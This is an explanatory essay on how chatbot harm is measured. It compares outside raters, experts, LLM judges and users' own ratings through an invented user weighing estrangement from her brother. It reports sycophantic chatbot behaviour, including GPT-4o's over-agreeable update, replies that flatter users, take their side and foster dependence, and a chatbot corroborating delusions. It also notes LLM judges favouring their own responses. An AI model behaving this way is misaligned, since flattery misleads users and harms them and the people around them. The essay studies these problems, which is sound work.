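# Bystander judgments and users' own experience as measures of chatbot harm

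## Who judges harm, and what they can see

To find out whether a chatbot harms people, companies and researchers usually show what it wrote to a judge who was not in the conversation (a crowdworker, survey respondent, clinician or second language model) and ask whether it looks harmful. They use the answers in safety tests, in published comparisons and to train later models. Each answer is a proxy judgment, used in place of measuring what happened to the person who had the conversation, which is slow, expensive and rarely done. Users also rate replies themselves with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Their ratings can differ from the outside judgments and from what happens to the users afterwards.

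In an invented example, a woman named Mara tells a chatbot late one evening that her brother has again borrowed money and forgotten their father's birthday. She asks whether she should cut him off. The chatbot replies that she has been patient for years and owes nobody access to her life, and it offers to draft the message. She presses thumbs-up and sends the draft. She has not mentioned that she is on sick leave or that her brother is her only visitor.

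### What each judge has to go on

A bystander rater, meaning someone who judges a conversation or a description of one without having taken part in it, sees little beyond the text. A crowdworker with forty more items to finish probably finds the reply warm and competent, and can't take the sick leave into account because the text doesn't mention it. It is also unclear how well such raters distinguish one quality from another. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) examines outsiders' ratings of transcripts from chatbots that make recommendations. Many of the supposedly separate qualities collapsed into one overall impression, a halo effect. The study did not cover harm, but if the same thing happens there, a kind tone will raise the safety score along with the others.

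An imagined user is a study participant who reads a vignette (a short written scenario) and answers as if they were Mara. This participant takes her place in the conversation but has to imagine the brother. Other studies pay people to type to a live chatbot, often still with nothing at stake. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots phrase feedback, participants read an assigned scenario, imagined themselves in the role and wrote a message to fit it. In one example, the user is thinking of buying a large new television. Participants experienced the chatbot's manner directly, but they did not have to live with the results of any decision in the scenario.

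Mara is the affected user, the person who had the conversation and lives with its consequences. That evening she knows more than any of these people about her brother, her health and the last twenty years. But she is angry, the chatbot has just told her she is right, and she does not know how things will turn out. A month later she knows whether her brother wrote back and whether she misses him. By then she may also have reasons to defend the decision, and the outcome affects how she remembers the evening.

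A close observer who has never seen the chat, such as a friend, relative or doctor, might still notice that the user has stopped going out. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of psychiatric patients' use of language models, notes that in some reported cases patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they wrote to it. A clinician in that position can see the patient's decline but not the chat, whereas a bystander rater sees only the chat.

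Experts who rate transcripts see the same material as crowdworkers but also draw on their experience with other patients, which differs from expert to expert. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot replies to mental-health messages on eight factors. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum, and was worst on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent clinical reason for the scores. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated 90 conversations on five dimensions reached 0.77 on a chance-corrected measure, so poor agreement is not inevitable, even on suicide. Neither study could check whether the clinicians were right, because neither had real users whose later condition could be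 compared with the ratings. The researchers wrote the messages themselves in the first study, and prompted software agents played the users in the second.

The last type of rater is the LLM judge, a language model that grades conversations in place of a human. *AICompanionBench* (2026), which tests such judges on companion chatbots, gives the judge a segment of conversation and has it assign a label of "Safe" or "Unsafe", one category from a list, and a score from 1 to 7. The categories include sexual behaviour, physical aggression, self-harm, control and manipulation. Mara's exchange would most plausibly be categorised as "No Harm". Developers usually check an LLM judge against human raters, who are also outside readers of the conversation. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in adolescent mental-health conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the majority of clinicians at 0.66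 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Three measures, and a definition of harm

These judges supply three different measures, which studies often merge under a word like "safety" or "quality". The first is harm as judged from the text. The second is user approval, meaning how the affected user rates the response at the time. The third is user outcome, meaning a measured change in the affected user's beliefs, behaviour, health or well-being. Mara's conversation would probably be judged harmless from the text, and she certainly approved of it, but nobody has yet measured the outcome. A blunter chatbot that asked how her brother had explained himself might have seemed cold to a rater and received a thumbs-down from Mara, yet left her better off.

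Two of these measures conflicted in April 2025 over an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that turned out to be markedly sycophantic (excessively agreeable and affirming). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", while the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. The pre-launch checks OpenAI describes covered test sets, experts' impressions, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but did not track how users fared.

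*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for chatbot companies to offer a mode built for long-term well-being, describes that omission as normal. Training now counts whatever the user endorses at the end of a turn as success. Regret, clarity and progress toward a goal only show up later, so somebody has to go back and ask about them, and the answers are hard to turn into a dense training signal. Research on mental health has a similar gap. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, includes studies that give chatbots written cases and compare the replies with clinical standards, so they measure text rather than outcomes. Other articles correlate problematic use with symptoms, which is closer to measuring an outcome but doesn't show which caused which.

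According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), an AI companion harms its user or another person if that person ends up worse off overall than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Being worse off than in one viable alternative is enough to establish harm. This definition follows what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, and it makes harm a causal relation. It also applies to a general chatbot like Mara's.

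Without the chatbot, Mara might have phoned a friend, slept on it, or sent a ruder message on her own at midnight. If she would have broken with her brother anyway, and no more gently, the chatbot did no harm compared with having no chatbot. It may still have done harm compared with a better chatbot, if a few questions from that one would have led her to wait a week and change her mind. The transcript doesn't show what would have happened in either case, so a rater who calls the reply harmful or harmless is guessing.

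A month later, Mara knows how things went but not how they would have gone otherwise. Clinicians have the same problem with a single patient. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, the clinicians counted the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not as the primary cause. It is hard to see how they could have been more exact. Researchers who randomly assign people to one chatbot, another, or none can estimate what would have happened otherwise on average across a group, but not for any one person in it.

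The definition also covers people who took no part in the conversation. Mara's brother may lose the most, and all three measures can still show no harm. Raters find little in the text to remind them of him. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies about a conflict were significantly less likely than non-sycophantic ones to mention the other person at all.

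### Missed harms, false alarms and rankings

A rater can miss a harm that is present or raise a false alarm by marking harm where there is none. If Mara ends up worse off and the crowdworker marks her conversation as harmless, the crowdworker has missed a harm. But if her brother had been violent for years and the break was overdue, a cautious rater who flags the same reply for encouraging isolation raises a false alarm.

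A measure can be full of both errors and still put chatbots in the right order. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the arithmetic for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect, and it carries over to harm. Let h be the share of a chatbot's conversations that harm the user, s the share of harmful conversations that the rater marks, and f the share of harmless ones that the rater marks by mistake. Then

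share marked = h × s + (1 − h) × f = f + (s − f) × h

The result generally differs from h unless the rater is perfect, but it rises whenever h rises, as long as s is larger than f. If s = 0.6 and f = 0.1, a chatbot that harms 10 users in 100 gets 15 marks, of which 6 are correct and 9 are false alarms. One that harms 20 in 100 gets 20 marks, of which 12 are correct and 8 are false alarms. The safer chatbot still gets fewer marks, even though most of them are false and the rater misses four of its ten harmed users.

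All of this assumes that the rater makes each error at the same rate for both chatbots. Suppose the more harmful chatbot is also more ingratiating, and its warmth lowers s to 0.2 and f to 0.05. The rater then gives it 8 marks and the other chatbot 15, so it looks about twice as safe even though it harms twice as many people. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal in real data on biology exam questions. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but two LLM judges, both much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, rated Gemma roughly 12 points less accurate.

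Some LLM judges rank chatbots much as users do, even though they often disagree with users about individual replies. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLM judges re-decide 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users put a request to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. The judges agreed poorly with users on single contests, with a median agreement of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the five still closely reproduced the users' ranking of nine chatbots, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.67 for two others and only 0.17 for the last. Some of the disagreement on single contests is presumably noise in the votes, which averages out over many contests.

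Without the users' votes, a company could not have told the good judges from the bad one, and agreement among the judges would not have solved the problem. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the site's operator, Arena, in which twelve judges voted on the same contests. Even when all twelve picked the same reply, the user had picked it only 60.6% of the time. Arena also reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do, the kind of one-sided error that distorts a ranking. All these contests use user approval as the standard, so a judge that does well in them tracks what users like, which is not evidence that it can find harm.

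### Harm that builds up

So far, the unit of assessment has been a single conversation. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the wrong unit for much of what people fear from chatbots. They define interaction harms as gradual changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that develop through repeated use. In their example, a college student talks to a companion chatbot every day for months. Each reply passes a standard safety test, but the student's decisions and attachments still shift.

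They describe several ways harm could emerge over many exchanges. A slight bias in one answer does little, but the same bias across many answers can shape how a person decides. An empathetic manner that is harmless once may, if it continues, draw the user into an unsuitable attachment. Some chatbot behaviours, such as professions of human-like desires, sometimes appear only after several turns, so a test of only the first reply would miss them. If Mara's conversation was the fortieth in which the chatbot took her side against somebody, the rater would see the same text as if it were the first, and most of the harm may lie in the other thirty-nine.

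Ibrahim and colleagues make two other criticisms. First, test prompts usually come from researchers or crowdworkers and assume that all users are alike. This leaves out vulnerable users, whose health, finances, isolation or state of mind makes the same response more dangerous. Second, finding manipulative language in a reply does not establish that it changed anyone's decision.

Clinical accounts fit the argument. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on chatbots and mental health, describes a minority of users who drift toward delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It also lists less obvious harms that can occur when nothing in the chat is overtly unsafe, including disrupted sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people. Anderson and colleagues cite families who describe weeks of growing reliance and rarely a single catastrophic reply. Relatives who read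 the chats afterwards saw ordinary supportive phrases that the user had taken as confirmation of a story increasingly detached from reality.

These reports describe people who were noticed because things went badly, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. Survey data on wider groups show weak signs of the same pattern. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longitudinal study, how intensively people used companions at the start had no significant direct association with their later well-being. More intensive use was linked to lower later well-being indirectly, through continued use, but the effects were tiny (standardised coefficients of −0.02 to −0.03). These associations don't establish that companion use lowers well-being, because people whose lives are getting worse may simply keep talking to the companion.

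Ibrahim and colleagues, who argue against testing outputs in isolation, accept that static tests work well for toxic or illegal content, where classifying the text is enough. They also think static tests could catch some interaction harms, but only if an experiment on real people has first linked a pattern in the text to a measured effect. A bystander rater could then look for that pattern.

### How judgments become training, and whose to trust

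The choice of judge matters beyond testing because developers also use these judgments to train the chatbot. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, people compare possible responses to the same message and rank them by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same responses. Third, the developer uses the resulting preference data to train a reward model, a second model that can score any response. Fourth, the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preferences. The procedure is the same whether the preference comes from a crowdworker who reads Mara's message or from Mara herself, through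 a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. If either of them prefers the reply that harms her, training makes similar replies more common.

Coyne also draws a distinction that helps in deciding whom to believe. A person's judgment can count as evidence because of what they know, or it can carry authority because of who they are.

As evidence, an outsider's judgment has the advantage of distance. The crowdworker is not angry with the brother and does not want to be flattered, whereas the wish for flattery distorts the user's own rating. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* rated the sycophantic model higher on quality and trust and said they were more likely to use it again, although it left them less willing to repair the conflict they had asked about. OpenAI's testers correctly judged GPT-4o, while its users misjudged it. But distance does not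 make a rater neutral. The psychiatrists who disagreed over the same replies were all outsiders, and each judged by their own clinical philosophy.

One reason to give weight to users' own judgments is that they know things evaluators don't. Jafari and colleagues point out that the same response may help one user and harm another, depending on characteristics that the evaluator cannot observe. Mara can observe them. She also has a claim to judge that doesn't depend on her accuracy, because it is her family and her life. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority simply as an annotator, and looks for it in representative groups. A representative group might well decide what chatbots in general should say about estrangement, but it is much less obvious that it could decide whether Mara is better off without her brother. An outsider with good data could, however, correct her about whether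 she has slept worse since the break.

Her authority does not make a thumbs-up conclusive either, because people can want something now and, on reflection, wish they didn't. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one but also wants to stop smoking. An outsider who overrules the immediate desire in favour of the reflective one can be accused of paternalism. Anderson and colleagues try to avoid this by having users choose in advance whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them. A chatbot that challenges users must give its reasons, and they can overrule it. Mara could then decide on an ordinary afternoon whether she wants a chatbot that argues with her at night.

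## Ratings by people outside the conversation

Researchers have asked outsiders to judge AI-generated images, hostile posts, emotional-support messages and replies from companion apps. The studies differ in who the raters are and how the questions are worded, and either difference can change how much harm is found.

### An early test with consumers

*Chatbots and Mental Health* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2023) found mental-health crises in a small but real share of users' conversations with companion apps, and the apps often failed to recognise distress or respond to it properly. In Study 3, an experiment with members of the public, consumers reacted badly to unhelpful and risky chatbot replies. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that such replies put AI companies' reputations at risk.

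The experiment suits that conclusion. Whether a bad reply embarrasses a company depends on what the public thinks of the reply, and Study 3 measured something close to that. The results are much weaker evidence of how the reply affects a person in a crisis, who may be too distressed to notice its faults, or may close the app in disgust and phone a friend.

Study 3 also used replies that the researchers already regarded as unhelpful or risky. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a test in which experimenters sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps of that period and classed over half of the replies as unhelpful or risky. Most people can see what is wrong with a reply that ignores a suicide threat. But Mara's chatbot was attentive and fluent, and Study 3 does not indicate how well consumers would judge a reply like that.

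### Harmful to whom?

A rater judging whether something is harmful must first decide whom it might harm. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had raters answer for two different audiences. The study used AI-generated images, so its figures don't carry over to chatbots, but safety questions about chatbot replies can be just as vague about who might be harmed.

The researchers recruited 637 people, who each looked at about 50 images from a set of 1,000. The images came from a collection of prompts designed to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Participants rated how harmful or offensive they found each image, and how harmful or offensive they thought other people would find it, on a five-point scale from 0 to 4.

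About 79% of the raters gave higher average scores for others than for themselves, 11% did the reverse, and 10% gave identical averages. The gap was small for most people but exceeded half a point for roughly a quarter. A company that asked raters only about harm to others would therefore record more harm than one that asked only about harm to themselves, even with the same raters and pictures.

The gap varied by group. White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. Men had a larger gap than women. The five ethnic groups in the study differed more in how they scored their own reactions (their averages were spread over 0.39 points) than in how they scored other people's (0.20 points). Asking about "others" may therefore hide some of the variety that a company recruits a diverse panel to capture.

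Nobody told the raters who the "others" were, so they could have been thinking of the general public, a particular minority or the most easily upset person they knew. For one image, made from a prompt involving a racial slur against Black people, every non-Black rater chose "unsafe" and every Black rater chose "safe". This is only one image, but it shows how badly people can misjudge what offends others when they take offence on their behalf.

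Both questions are also about how people would react to the image. With a violent or degrading image, that reaction may be most of the harm. But much of the effect of advice comes later, and neither question covers that.

Irrelevant features of the images also affected the ratings. Some raters called badly rendered faces disturbing, although the instructions did not mention image quality, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. This resembles the halo effect in ratings of chatbot transcripts, where a rater's judgment of one quality affects their judgment of another.

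### Members of a group and outsiders

One remedy is to identify the people at risk and ask some of them. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) did this in *ModelCitizens* with posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. They recruited 828 raters in the United States and asked whether each post would be toxic to the group it was about. Each post received six ratings, three from members of that group (the in-group) and three from others (the out-group).

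The posts are short statements in the style of social media from an existing collection of machine-written text about minorities, so they aren't chatbot conversations either. For most of the 6,822 items, the researchers had GPT-4o add an earlier comment and a reply so that raters saw the statement as part of an exchange.

In-group and out-group raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues treat the in-group's view as correct, so they count each disagreement as either a missed harm or a false alarm ("amplified harm" in their terms). Out-group raters made more false alarms than misses on posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. On posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. The two kinds of error were closer to equal in number on posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

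Outsiders miss harm to some groups and raise false alarms about others, so a general instruction can't fix both errors. If a company told its raters to be more cautious, they would catch more of the harm to Asian people but raise even more false alarms about women. Showing outsiders the surrounding conversation reduced disagreement on posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, mainly because outsiders then missed more harm.

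In-group ratings are a sensible standard for what a group finds toxic, but in-group raters are still bystanders. A Muslim rater knows better than most outsiders how a remark about headscarves comes across, but still has to guess how it would affect a particular woman who received it from a stranger.

People who share a relevant experience also disagree with one another. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) put 175 prompts about disability to three language models and collected 525 replies. Some prompts were hostile, and others were ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. One bad answer to that question told the user to touch the hot pan. The four raters had expertise in accessibility or in probing AI systems for failures, and between them had lived experience of mobility impairments, neurodiversity, mental illness and low vision. Two of them labelled each reply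 as harmful or safe.

Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.31, with a range from 0.10 to 0.72. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two raters achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement equals 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. The raters in *DisaBench* gave the same label to 382 of the 525 replies, or 73%, but they called most replies safe, which makes agreement by chance likely. The published totals imply that a rater marked about 26% of replies as harmful on average, and two people who did that at random would agree about 61% of the time. The actual raters beat chance by 12 percentage points out of a possible 39, which gives a score of about 0.31.

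Raters agreed most on physical danger and stereotyping. They agreed least on pity, with a kappa of 0.09, and on erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters, with 0.18, though these two figures rest on only about 30 replies each. Kim and colleagues argue that disabled people disagree about what counts as pity or erasure, and that vague instructions didn't cause the low agreement, since the same instructions produced agreement on physical danger. That seems plausible, because most people can see why touching a hot pan is dangerous, but an admiring remark about someone's courage can please one disabled reader and insult another.

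With this much disagreement, the harm rate depends on how a study settles disputes. Both raters marked 67 of the 525 replies as harmful, and they split on another 143. The rate is 13% if harm requires both votes and 40% if one is enough. Kim and colleagues gave the disputed replies to a fifth rater, who had experience of testing AI systems but no lived experience of disability. This rater called 57 of them harmful, which produced the published rate of 23.6%. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest rate, followed by Grok-3 and Phi-4, whether the researchers left out the disputed replies or used the fifth rater's decisions. The labels therefore support this ranking better than they support any particular estimate of the harm rate.

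### Bringing a rater's own experience to mind

People recruited for their relevant experience may not think of it when they are rating many items. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested a way of bringing it to mind. Their 104 participants rated ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender, again rather than chatbot replies. The researchers had generated the posts to sound like ordinary opinion while carrying a hostile meaning that people from the targeted group might recognise.

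Before rating anything, 60 of the participants read a vignette on the same theme, such as a town hall meeting about housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked them about their own connection to the subject, for up to five turns, and turned their answers into a short first-person account that they could reread while rating the posts. The other 44 rated the posts without these steps.

The average harm rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.12 in the first group and 2.78 in the second. The first group chose "clearly harmful" for 17.3% of its ratings and the second group for 9.5%. Of the 30 posts, 25 received a higher average after the interview.

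It is uncertain whether the interview helped people see real harm. Someone who has just spent several minutes discussing their identity with a researcher's chatbot can guess what the study is about, and may mark more harm to please the researchers. Munir and colleagues raise this possibility. Their main evidence against it is that agreement fell after the interview, when a shared wish to please should have made the ratings more alike. This is only partly reassuring, because a hint that personal experience matters could easily make the ratings of people with different experiences diverge while raising the average.

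Selecting participants for direct experience of the topic had much less effect on its own. These participants found the posts more relevant to their lives, but their harm ratings did not differ detectably from other people's. If that holds for chatbot replies, a company can't assume that a panel with relevant experience will produce different ratings. The researchers chose posts on which background should matter, so the interview would probably have a smaller effect on ordinary material.

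### Comfort and agreement in emotional support

The reply Mara received was warm and also took her side. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether outside raters can tell warmth from side-taking. They worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours that a supportive reply may contain, and used a statistical analysis to sort them into three groups.

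In the first group, soothing, the chatbot tells users that their feelings are understandable, calms them or affirms their worth. In reframing, it offers another way to see what happened, explains the reaction in general psychological terms or gently questions the user's view of who is to blame. In endorsing, it agrees with the user's account of causes and motives, agrees about who is at fault or heightens the emotion. If the chatbot tells Mara that it makes sense to feel hurt, it soothes her. If it asks whether her brother might be ashamed about the money, it reframes. If it tells her that he clearly doesn't respect her, it endorses, because it presents a guess about his motives as fact.

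Endorsement was almost uncorrelated with soothing (0.04), so a reply's warmth is almost no help in predicting whether it also endorses. Endorsement was mostly calm agreement with the user's version of events, and heightened emotion was less common.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 posts from Reddit communities where people vent or ask for advice. It answered each post three times, first with no special instruction, then told to reply as a close friend of the poster, and finally told to reply as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges scored the replies for all nine behaviours.

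Both personas soothed more than the default. The friend also endorsed more and reframed slightly less, while the therapist did the opposite. These average shifts are modest but add up over many conversations. The share of replies that stated unproven motives or outcomes as fact was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist. Users who were venting got more endorsement than users who asked for advice, and the gap between friend and therapist was also wider when users were venting.

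To find out what ordinary readers notice, Chi and colleagues showed replies to 94 American adults recruited online. Each participant read one post and its three replies, in random order, without being told that a chatbot had written the replies. Participants looked for the same nine behaviours, using simplified instructions, and rated how helpful and desirable each reply was. About three people judged each reply. As the standard for comparison, the study used the coding of two people with clinical training, recruited through a university counselling programme, who had independently coded 60 of the 90 replies.

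The table gives the persona effects in standard deviations relative to the default. The lay raters' results show how their majority vote compared with the experts' judgment in cases where both experts agreed.

| Behaviour | Friend persona | Therapist persona | Present, and lay raters marked it | Absent, and lay raters left it unmarked | Kappa between the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
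| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

Lay raters caught 60% of the endorsement that both experts had found, and they correctly left 86% of the cases without endorsement unmarked (their specificity). They spotted most of the soothing but also marked it in many places where the experts did not. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another about endorsement, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The LLM judges came closer to the experts' average than the lay raters did.

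Suppose a company asks such raters to check 1,000 responses, of which 300 endorse. The raters catch 180 of the 300 and miss the other 120, or two in five. They also mistakenly mark 98 of the 700 responses that don't endorse, or 14%. More than a third of their 278 marks are therefore wrong, but the raters appear to have done well because their total is close to the true total of 300.

Errors like these also make chatbots look more alike than they are. A second chatbot that endorses in 100 of 1,000 responses would receive 186 marks. The first chatbot endorses three times as often but gets only one and a half times as many marks.

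The 60% is an uncertain estimate, based on 18 out of 30 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 75%, so the raters might catch anywhere from 126 to 225 of the 300. The study counted each of the three endorsing behaviours in a reply as a separate case, so one reply could supply up to three, and the rate for whole replies might differ. The calculation also leaves out behaviours the experts were split on, which are presumably harder to judge, so lay raters may do worse on a full set of replies.

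The raters' overall opinions didn't reveal the difference between the personas either. On a scale from 0 to 4, average helpfulness was 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default. The raters did notice some differences in style, identifying the persona 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, mostly because they recognised the therapist. A company choosing between the personas by these helpfulness scores would have no reason to avoid the one that endorsed more.

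The 94 participants read replies to somebody else's post and had nothing of their own at stake, so none of them was a user, despite the study's title. An upset user may be worse at noticing endorsement because they hoped to hear it, but may in some cases be better at it because they know the person the chatbot is describing. Mara, for example, could tell at once if the chatbot had invented a motive that did not fit her brother. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were judging support meant for others.

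The study also did not measure how the replies affected anyone. Experiments on sycophancy have measured how affirming replies change participants' intentions, but this study examined only the text. As Chi and colleagues point out, endorsement can be the right response to someone whom others have treated badly. The 120 missed endorsements therefore can't be counted as 120 missed harms, because some would do no damage and a few might be what the user needed to hear.

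### Specialists as the standard

Chi and colleagues scored the lay raters against two experts, who also had trouble with endorsement. The experts' kappa was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, which runs from near chance to good agreement. Lay raters did miss behaviour that both experts saw, but there was a shared expert view of endorsement only for the material on which these two experts agreed.

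Jafari and colleagues give the most detailed explanation of why raters disagree. In their study, three psychiatrists scored the same 360 replies and agreed poorly. Interviews showed that one put safety first and generally passed a reply that avoided active harm, even if it did little good. Another worried that a cold or generic reply, however safe, would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third looked for cultural context and for clear statements of what an AI can't do, and gave the lowest scores overall.

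The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply was clear enough about the chatbot's limits. The third psychiatrist gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so the third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2 out of 5. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to be a therapist. The first gave 170 replies a 4, and the third gave 163 of those a 2.

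The usual way to handle such differences is to average the scores. A 4 and a 2 become a 3, which suggests a middling reply, although one psychiatrist thought it good and the other thought it inadequate. A chatbot trained on the averages would learn from scores that none of the three psychiatrists had given. Averaging does cancel out random slips, and the psychiatrists' combined score was more reliable than any single score, but its reliability was still only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the quality they were rating.

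Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would make the psychiatrists agree more, because the three understood the instructions and differed over what good care requires. They had already spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice cases. This doubt may be too pessimistic, since a rule that every reply must remind the user that they are talking to an AI would have removed much of the disagreement about limits. But the rule would also have decided the clinical question in advance, in favour of the third psychiatrist. When experts follow a detailed rulebook, their agreement partly reflects the choices of whoever wrote it.

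Raters with high overall agreement can also disagree seriously about some cases. The clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* agreed well overall, at 0.77. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", which made up 27.5% of 229 disagreements, or about 63 cases. A company that looked only at the overall figure would miss these cases, which it most needs to examine.

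Anyone who uses specialists as the standard should therefore keep the individual scores available alongside the average, and shouldn't treat a single expert's label as the truth. Specialists are more reliable when they judge whether a reply contains something definite, such as a suggestion to contact a crisis line, than when they judge whether it will harm its reader, because judging harm requires them to imagine the reader. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues, "I might imagine a different person than you do." If one expert pictures Mara with a circle of close friends and another pictures her alone on sick leave, they can agree on every clinical principle and still score the reply to her differently.

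Outside raters also can't see what happens next. Another of the psychiatrists gave the example of a reply that tells someone they are doing fine, which may feel supportive at the time but delay treatment for years. Prediction is hard even with the patient in the room. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgment predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. Clinicians can at least ask another question and see the patient again the following week.

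## The same conversation judged from inside and outside

None of the raters described so far could ask the person who received a reply what it was like. Some researchers have people label their own conversations or posts, have outsiders label the same material, and then check how well the two sets of labels match.

### Predicting what a user wanted

In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven adults in the United States held 200 conversations with chatbots about randomly assigned topics, such as debt or breakups. The participants drew on their own lives and didn't know which of eight language models they were talking to. They rated their mood before and after on a standard list of 20 mood words, and could tag any message with an emotion they had felt.

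After the conversation, participants went back over each chatbot reply and answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it asked a follow-up question or made a moral judgement. They answered each question twice, first for what the reply had done and then for what they would have wanted it to do. The chatbot used the second set of answers to write a new reply, and the participant wrote a third, then compared the three in pairs. Participants also reported what they had wanted from the conversation as a whole and how well the chatbot's responses had met their needs.

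In a small pilot, three raters read seven of the conversations and tried to predict the participants' answers. The last two rows of the table use scores from 0 to 1. The score for goals is the number of goals that both people chose, divided by the number that either chose. The emotion score, F1, combines the share of the participant's tags that the rater found (recall) with the share of the rater's tags that were right (precision):

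F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| What the rater predicted | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted a reply to do (yes or no) | 81% | 80% | 74% |
| Which of two replies the user preferred | 50% | 72% | 63% |
| How well the chatbot fitted the user's needs (four options) | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| What the user was looking for | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
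| Which emotions the user tagged | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The raters did best on the yes-or-no questions. Going by the published agreement figures, two raters would agree on 52–58% of these by chance, so scores of 74–81% reflect real information about the users, though some of it is probably about people in general. Few users want a moral judgement from a chatbot, and a rater who knows that can score well without understanding the particular user.

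Choosing between two whole replies was much harder. Rater 1 did no better than chance, and raters 1 and 3 agreed with each other no more often than chance. Even rater 2's 72% may overstate how well an outsider can predict a user's preferences, because one of the three replies was the participant's own. Participants presumably tended to prefer their own reply, so a rater could score higher by spotting the human writing.

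The raters were worst at identifying users' goals, such as venting, getting advice or calming down. The transcripts may have contained enough information to identify these goals, because the best language model scored 0.71 on this question across all 200 conversations. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the raters may have ticked too few of the available goals.

Lubrano and colleagues also tested eleven language models on the full set. The models were right 83–86% of the time about what a reply had done and 77–83% of the time about what the user had wanted it to do. Every model did worse on the second question. They predicted which of two replies the user preferred 45–65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 came first and second at this, but last and second-last at predicting the behaviour users wanted, so doing well on one part of the user's view doesn't guarantee doing well on another.

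The models also identified users' emotions less accurately when the users had a mental-health diagnosis. On a version of the emotion score that gives credit for near misses, they averaged 0.31 for participants without a diagnosis and 0.20 for those with one, and all eleven models showed the drop. Only five participants had a diagnosis, so the difference may come from how those five express themselves. If it holds more widely, LLM judges are less accurate for some of the users for whom a mistake matters most.

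### Noise in the user's own answers

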